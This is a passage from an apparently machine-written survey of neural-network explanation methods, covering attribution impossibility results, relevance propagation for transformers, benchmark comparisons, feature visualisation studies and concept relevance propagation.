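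It also affects the tests. If blacking out part of a photograph lowers every class score by 3, a pixel-flipping test that measures the score would count that part as very important, although no probability has changed. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. The large study of pixel-flipping by Samek and colleagues had used class scores.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

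*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and others, concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

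An example with one feature shows the problem. Take two models:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x above it

A and B both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the reference, a complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both models, because x is the only feature and the output differs by 1. But raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall.

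Two models can also behave identically near an input but receive different attributions. Let C(x) equal x above 0.5 and 9x − 4 below it. C is identical to A near x = 1, but its output at 0 is −4, so its attribution is 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for models with many features. A sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model that combines any chosen attribution with any chosen behaviour near the input. Suppose a user wants to know whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's score. Among models with the same attribution, some would raise the score and others would not, so a rule that uses only the attribution can do no better than guessing.

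The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and gives the correct answer for very small changes. It also does not directly cover LRP or deep Taylor decomposition, because their results depend on the network's layers as well as on the function. The problem in the example still affects them, because when there is only one feature, a method that divides up the whole score must give it all to that feature, whichever way the function slopes. The basic LRP rule avoids this wherever it equals gradient times input, because dividing each relevance by its input, if the input is not zero, gives back the gradient.

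This limits what a reader can infer from an attribution alone, but the attribution can still correctly explain the difference from the reference. To find out what a higher income would do, the user can change the income and run the model again.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry much the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable across models and complete. The program Lean checked the proof. Equally good models can rely on such features in opposite orders. For example, one may rely more on a person's height in centimetres and another on their height in inches. A faithful ranking puts centimetres first for one model and inches first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must rank one feature above the other. The theorem does not rule out a faithful explanation of a single trained model,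 but retraining that model may change its explanation without making its predictions any better or worse.

### Relevance in transformers and language models

LRP's original rules assume that each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention layers. These layers take weighted averages of information from different words, or tokens, and compute the weights from the tokens. Their output therefore includes products of two quantities that both depend on the input.

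When an attention weight multiplies a value, gradient times input counts the product twice. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. The derivative with respect to the weight is 4, so the weight's contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The value's contribution is also 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the contributions add up to 4, twice the output. One solution treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP instead gives half to each factor, so both receive 1 in this example.

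Although these rules look complicated, they are cheap to compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form that closely follows AttnLRP:

relevance = input × modified gradient

LRP for transformers computes a modified gradient in an ordinary backward pass, using different local derivatives at the nonlinear functions, attention layers and normalisation layers. It therefore needs about as much computation as a saliency map.

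*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids the extra effort of writing separate rules for every architecture by defining rules for basic operations such as multiplication and addition. Across 15 models for images, sound and text, its program handled 31,464 of 31,465 operations, including all 1,787 in the language model Llama 3.2-1B and all 3,421 in Mamba, a model that does not use attention. These counts measure how widely the program works, not whether its explanations are right.

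Researchers also use relevance inside language models to look for circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a task. The direct method is to replace one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and see how the output changes, which takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from the gradient. Relevance patching (2025) does the same but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that LRP's rules give.

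A single tanh unit shows how this can help or hurt accuracy. If its input is 3 on one prompt and 0 on another, its output falls from 0.995 to 0. The curve is nearly flat at 3, with a slope of about 0.01, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. LRP uses the ratio of output to input, 0.995/3, and predicts the fall exactly. If the input on the second prompt is 1 instead, the output falls by 0.23, but the gradient predicts 0.02 and LRP predicts 0.66. LRP's coefficients work best when the second prompt brings the activation close to zero. Checking a proposed circuit still requires replacing the activation directly.

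### The newest comparisons

Recent evaluations mostly favour LRP over simple gradients, though the choice of rule matters. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the comparison below. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, so higher is better. Lower pixel-flipping scores are better. Instability measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

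| Method | Pointing game | Pixel-flipping | Average instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 0.60 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 0.5 | 0.775 | 5.14 | 0.98 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 2 | 0.699 | 4.91 | 0.97 |
| LRP, mixed rules with γ = 2 | 0.842 | 4.53 | 0.49 |

The mixed version uses the pixel rule at the input, the gamma rule in the layers above and the epsilon rule near the output. It has the best result in every column. With the epsilon rule alone, the larger ε does better on pixel-flipping and worse on the pointing game, so one test is not enough to choose between the settings. None of the three measures directly tests for the weakness that Sixt and co-workers found, which is that the heatmap may not change with the class. Such a test would be especially useful here because a large γ brings the gamma rule close to the rule with α =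 1 and β = 0.

LRP also did well on data that people cannot easily judge by eye. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applied it to a transformer that classifies recordings of brain activity during real or imagined movements. Removing the most relevant parts of each recording lowered the model's score about 15.5 times as much as removing parts at random, by the area measure that Samek and colleagues introduced. A single ranking for all recordings, based on average LRP relevance, was 7.6 times as effective as random removal. The equivalent ranking from gradient times input was only slightly better than random. The results varied widely between recordings and came from one trained model.

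In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), the researchers masked genes in order of relevance, using rankings from separate sets of cells. LRP had the highest faithfulness on every architecture. It scored 1.198, 1.085 and 4.948 in three comparisons where gradient times input scored −0.600, −0.121 and 0.268. However, the researchers had used the same kind of test to choose the LRP rules for each architecture. This gave LRP an advantage over methods with nothing to tune, although the gaps are large.

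In a broader comparison, *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on all families of vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. Scores on one common measure, Faithfulness Correlation, were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where the measure was defined. Earlier rankings that relied on it may therefore mean little.

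Tests disagree partly because they leave some choices unstated. Sarpong and Commey trace many reported failures to such choices, for example the baseline or the backward rule. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The attributions must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs. The paper argues that gradient methods fail to predict these effects because the changes people care about are larger than the tiny ones a gradient describes.

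By this definition, removing the copyright tag was a better test than adding one. Most horse photographs in the collection had no tag, so a horse without one was a familiar kind of input. Adding a tag to a sports car produced an unfamiliar image. The resulting change of label shows how strongly the classifier could react to the tag, but is weaker evidence of how it treated ordinary photographs.

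## 2017 to 2026: do synthetic images show what a unit detects?

Activation maximisation had a similar history to heatmaps after 2017. Researchers made its images much clearer, then began to test whether people could learn anything correct from them. By then, most researchers called the method feature visualisation.

### Clearer images without a generator

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) produced detailed, colourful images for GoogLeNet without a generator, so no second network could influence what the objects looked like. Their main change was to have the search adjust wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger, so Olah and colleagues scaled the waves to make each step change the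 broad ones more.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient for them is (3, −1). Ordinary gradient ascent brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which adds fine contrast. Now describe the same pixels by a shared part u and a difference v:

x₁ = 2u + v

x₂ = 2u − v

By the chain rule, the gradient is 4 for u and 4 for v. With a step size of 0.1, both rise by 0.4, so both pixels become brighter, x₁ by 1.2 and x₂ by 0.4. The activation has the same peaks as before, but the search takes a different route and may end at a different peak.

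Before each step, they also randomly shifted, rescaled and rotated the image by small amounts. Fine patterns that excite a unit only when exactly aligned lose their effect under these changes, so the search favours sturdier patterns. Finally, they generated several images at once and penalised similarity between them. For one unit, a single image had looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The varied images suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur, and photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture. However, the penalty can add unrelated details, because any difference between the images reduces it.

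The method worked less well on newer, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that its images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, describes each wave by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which determines where its light and dark bands lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still form recognisable shapes.

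The group gave the images to six other classifiers, which assigned 48% to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, depending on the networks involved, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. When Fel and colleagues left out MACO's random crops and noise, the images looked less like photographs, but the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7. They also acknowledged that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a fault in a network, so fixing the magnitudes poses the same dilemma as the image prior, in a milder form.

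### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each unit was a channel of GoogLeNet, meaning one filter applied at every position, and its activation was the average over positions. Participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

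The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method. With ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance (50%). In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear images were not significantly easier than random ones.

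Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural images. That is reasonable for most users, but it does not settle which kind of image better predicts a unit's response to unusual inputs.

Olah and colleagues had also argued for synthetic images on the grounds that optimisation separates the cause of a unit's response, such as a dog's eyes, from whatever merely accompanies it in photographs, such as the rest of the face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least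 in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

The 323 participants, recruited online, were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% without any reference images. They scored between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the key patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. The test may have missed finer distinctions, because a large square cannot always separate an eye from the face around it. But the results showed no sign that synthetic images give the special insight into causes they were supposed to provide.

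Fel and colleagues used a similar task with 174 people and three networks. MACO's images helped participants significantly more than images from the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no images. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict. The study did not include photographs as reference images, so it does not show whether MACO's images help as much as photographs do.

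The task has not become easier with larger and newer networks. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about a million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, one of the oldest. Photographs beat synthetic images wherever the researchers compared the two. Adversarial training made the synthetic images for one network considerably more helpful, but still less helpful than photographs.

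These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers then used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the top and bottom 1% of activations. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. People who can recognise the photographs that activate a unit most may therefore know little about how it responds to the rest.

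### What photographs leave out

Photographs show a unit's response across its whole range of activations, while an optimised image shows only the extreme. But a given dataset may lack many of the images that would reveal a unit's preference, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. The photograph that activates a unit most strongly can also mislead. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found that the photograph with the highest "Siberian husky" score in one classifier belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs.

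Synthetic images are also useful when the training data are unavailable. Bykov and colleagues synthesised images for the units of a layer and compared how the units responded to them. Units that responded very differently from the others often detected watermarks or other features unrelated to the task. This method can suggest which units to investigate, even if the images are poor predictors of responses to ordinary photographs.

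### Different routes to the same activation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network to see why synthetic images might predict so poorly. If a synthetic cat excites the "cat" output because it has the features of a cat, it should also excite many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this on GoogLeNet by comparing the rank order of activations in each layer for the two kinds of image. They scaled similarity so that 0 is the level between photographs of different classes and 1 is the level between photographs of the same class.

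The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference is expected because synthetic images have unusual colours and repeated parts, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the simplest features may differ. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, so a good synthetic image of a cat should produce a similar response there to a photograph of one. The result covers one network and the 2017 method, and it is good evidence that images made by this method often activate a unit strongly through different processing in the network than photographs do.

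They also proved a limit on what any such image can reveal. Suppose a user knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Consider two possible units, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

f = (2x₁ + x₂) / 3

g = (x₁ + 2x₂) / 3

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so activation maximisation gives identical pictures for them. At (1, 0), however, f is 0.67 and g is 0.33, so the user cannot tell from the pictures whether the activation there is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

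The proof extends this to neural networks in general, including trained ones, and to units whose activation never falls when a pixel gets brighter. Without further knowledge, the only guess with a guaranteed error bound is halfway between the two extremes. Predictions become reliable if the unit is a weighted sum of a single input, and partly reliable if its activation is known to change only slowly.

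For the simplest units, the result depends on how the input is limited. If the search instead fixes the input's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best input for f points along (2, 1) and the best for g points along (1, 2), so the images distinguish the two units. Fixing the norm does not solve the problem for deep networks, where a unit's behaviour away from its peak can still vary in many ways. The theorem concerns only guarantees, however, so an image can still be informative in practice. Participants in the human studies beat chance, at least on easy comparisons.

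Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that its synthetic images are misleading but its predictions barely change. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

A single image is especially unhelpful for a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. When Olah and colleagues generated varied images for one GoogLeNet unit, they obtained cats, foxes and car bodies. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

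Suppose a layer with two units represents "cat" by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "car" by (0.8, −0.6). Before any nonlinear function, the activations are

first unit = 0.8 × cat + 0.8 × car

second unit = 0.6 × cat − 0.6 × car

The first unit responds equally to cats and cars, so activation maximisation may produce an image of either or a mixture. But if we multiply the first unit's activation by 0.6 and the second's by 0.8 and add the results, the car terms cancel and we get 0.96 × cat. Activation maximisation works just as well on this combination, since it also has a gradient.

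The right combination of units is hard to find. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that they hardly knew how to choose meaningful directions. Random ones often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. Later methods learn the directions from a network's activations. Fel and colleagues, for example, broke activations down into a few recurring patterns, then made images for the most important patterns in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *ContextBench*, a 2025 benchmark for similar searches in language models, recommends features found by sparse autoencoders as more precise targets than single units.

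Researchers can also continue to study single units but describe each one in more detail. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to describe the texts that activate a unit and to split the description into separate conditions. With either approach, a clear result does not prove that the network uses the concept, so researchers still have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

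### Vision transformers

Transformers have no convolutional filters, and in 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel wrote that there was still no generally accepted way to produce synthetic images for them. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied the same procedure, a search over waves with random transformations, to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. For all four, the images for "ladybug" showed red and black spots, and those for "monarch butterfly" showed orange and black wings. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines. Units in its earliest layers responded most strongly to dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns extended across the whole image.

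Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse images to attention, which lets every part of the picture influence every other part. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they judged the images by eye. The search may work better on convolutional networks.

*DEXTER* (2025) returns to using a generator, but searches for a text prompt. A diffusion model turns the prompt into an image, and the classifier under study computes the chosen unit's activation. The gradient passes back through the whole chain to improve the prompt. This produces a realistic image with a description in words, although the diffusion model can add details that the classifier does not need.

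### Searching for text

Gradient ascent cannot be run directly on text, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts. Language models convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and researchers can run gradient ascent on those numbers instead. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) did this for single units of the language model BERT. The resulting list usually doesn't match any real token, and replacing it with the list for the nearest real token can lose most of the activation.

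Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched among real tokens instead. Strongly exciting prompts tend to be gibberish, so they maximised

activation − λ × average surprise

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to each next token. A larger λ favours more natural text. The search works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of λ.
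2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most at each position, and keep the best 512.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, changing one token in each copy to a random choice from that list.
4. Run the model on all the copies, and keep the best prompt for each λ.
5. Repeat this 300 times, occasionally restarting from a single good prompt to escape local peaks.

The gradient only suggests candidates here. Replacing a token is a large change, so the search measures its real effect before accepting it.

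In one test on the language model Pythia-12B, researchers searched for prompts that would make "dog" the next word without containing the word themselves. A fairly natural prompt about animals that can startle people put the score for "dog" about 1 above the next-best score, while a nearly meaningless prompt put it 4.6 above. For text, too, the input that produces the strongest response is often very different from what the model normally processes.

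Thompson and colleagues studied one unit in the tenth layer more closely. It responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple", and responded even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example". Here the synthetic inputs revealed responses that a search through ordinary text would probably have missed. But in 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could be badly misleading. Below an activation of about 5, many unrelated prompts also excited the unit, and the researchers did not try to explain those.

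### Which units did this prediction use?

Even a perfect picture of what every unit detects would not show which of those features mattered for a particular photograph. A heatmap shows which regions of the photograph mattered, but not what the network detected in them. If it marks a bird's head, the network may have used the head's colour, its shape or the eye.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) combined the two kinds of explanation in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. LRP gives every hidden unit a relevance score for the prediction. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) selects one unit, sets the relevance of the others in its layer to zero, and passes that unit's relevance down to the pixels to produce a heatmap for it alone.

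In the worked example from the section on LRP, the basic rule gives the inputs relevances of (1, 2) through h₁ and (6, −4) through h₂, which add up to the full explanation, (7, −2). Overall, x₂ counted against the output, but only the separate relevances show that it counted for the output through h₁ and against it through h₂.

To show what a unit detects, Achtibat and colleagues display photographs in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than most active. They crop or mask these photographs to the parts that mattered. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly marked the head. CRP separated units for red spots and black eyes on the head from units for dotted plumage on the body, and the dots contributed most. The researchers named the units by looking at the examples, so another viewer might describe the units differently.

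A unit's activation and its relevance can differ greatly. In one network, four units all responded to buttons. For a photograph of a laptop, the unit for keyboard layouts counted in favour of the correct class, while those for round buttons counted against it. For a remote control, the opposite was true. Pictures of what activates these units would have made them look almost interchangeable.

In another case, CRP traced part of a prediction of "safe" to a watermark. Switching off the 20 most relevant units in that region one after another showed that they had contributed to the prediction but had not been decisive. One of them also responded to similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and screws, and was legitimately used to recognise a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. CRP helps with such polysemantic units because it can select examples separately for each class and so show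 a unit's different uses. Its results, like LRP's, depend on the choice of rule.

The group asked participants to decide from an explanation whether a black border around the image had affected the prediction. The test used two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on the border.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
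| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants knew which fault to look for, so the study does not show that they would have found an unknown one. Two of the researchers had helped develop LRP, on which CRP is based. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods tested. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although their accuracy was close to chance.
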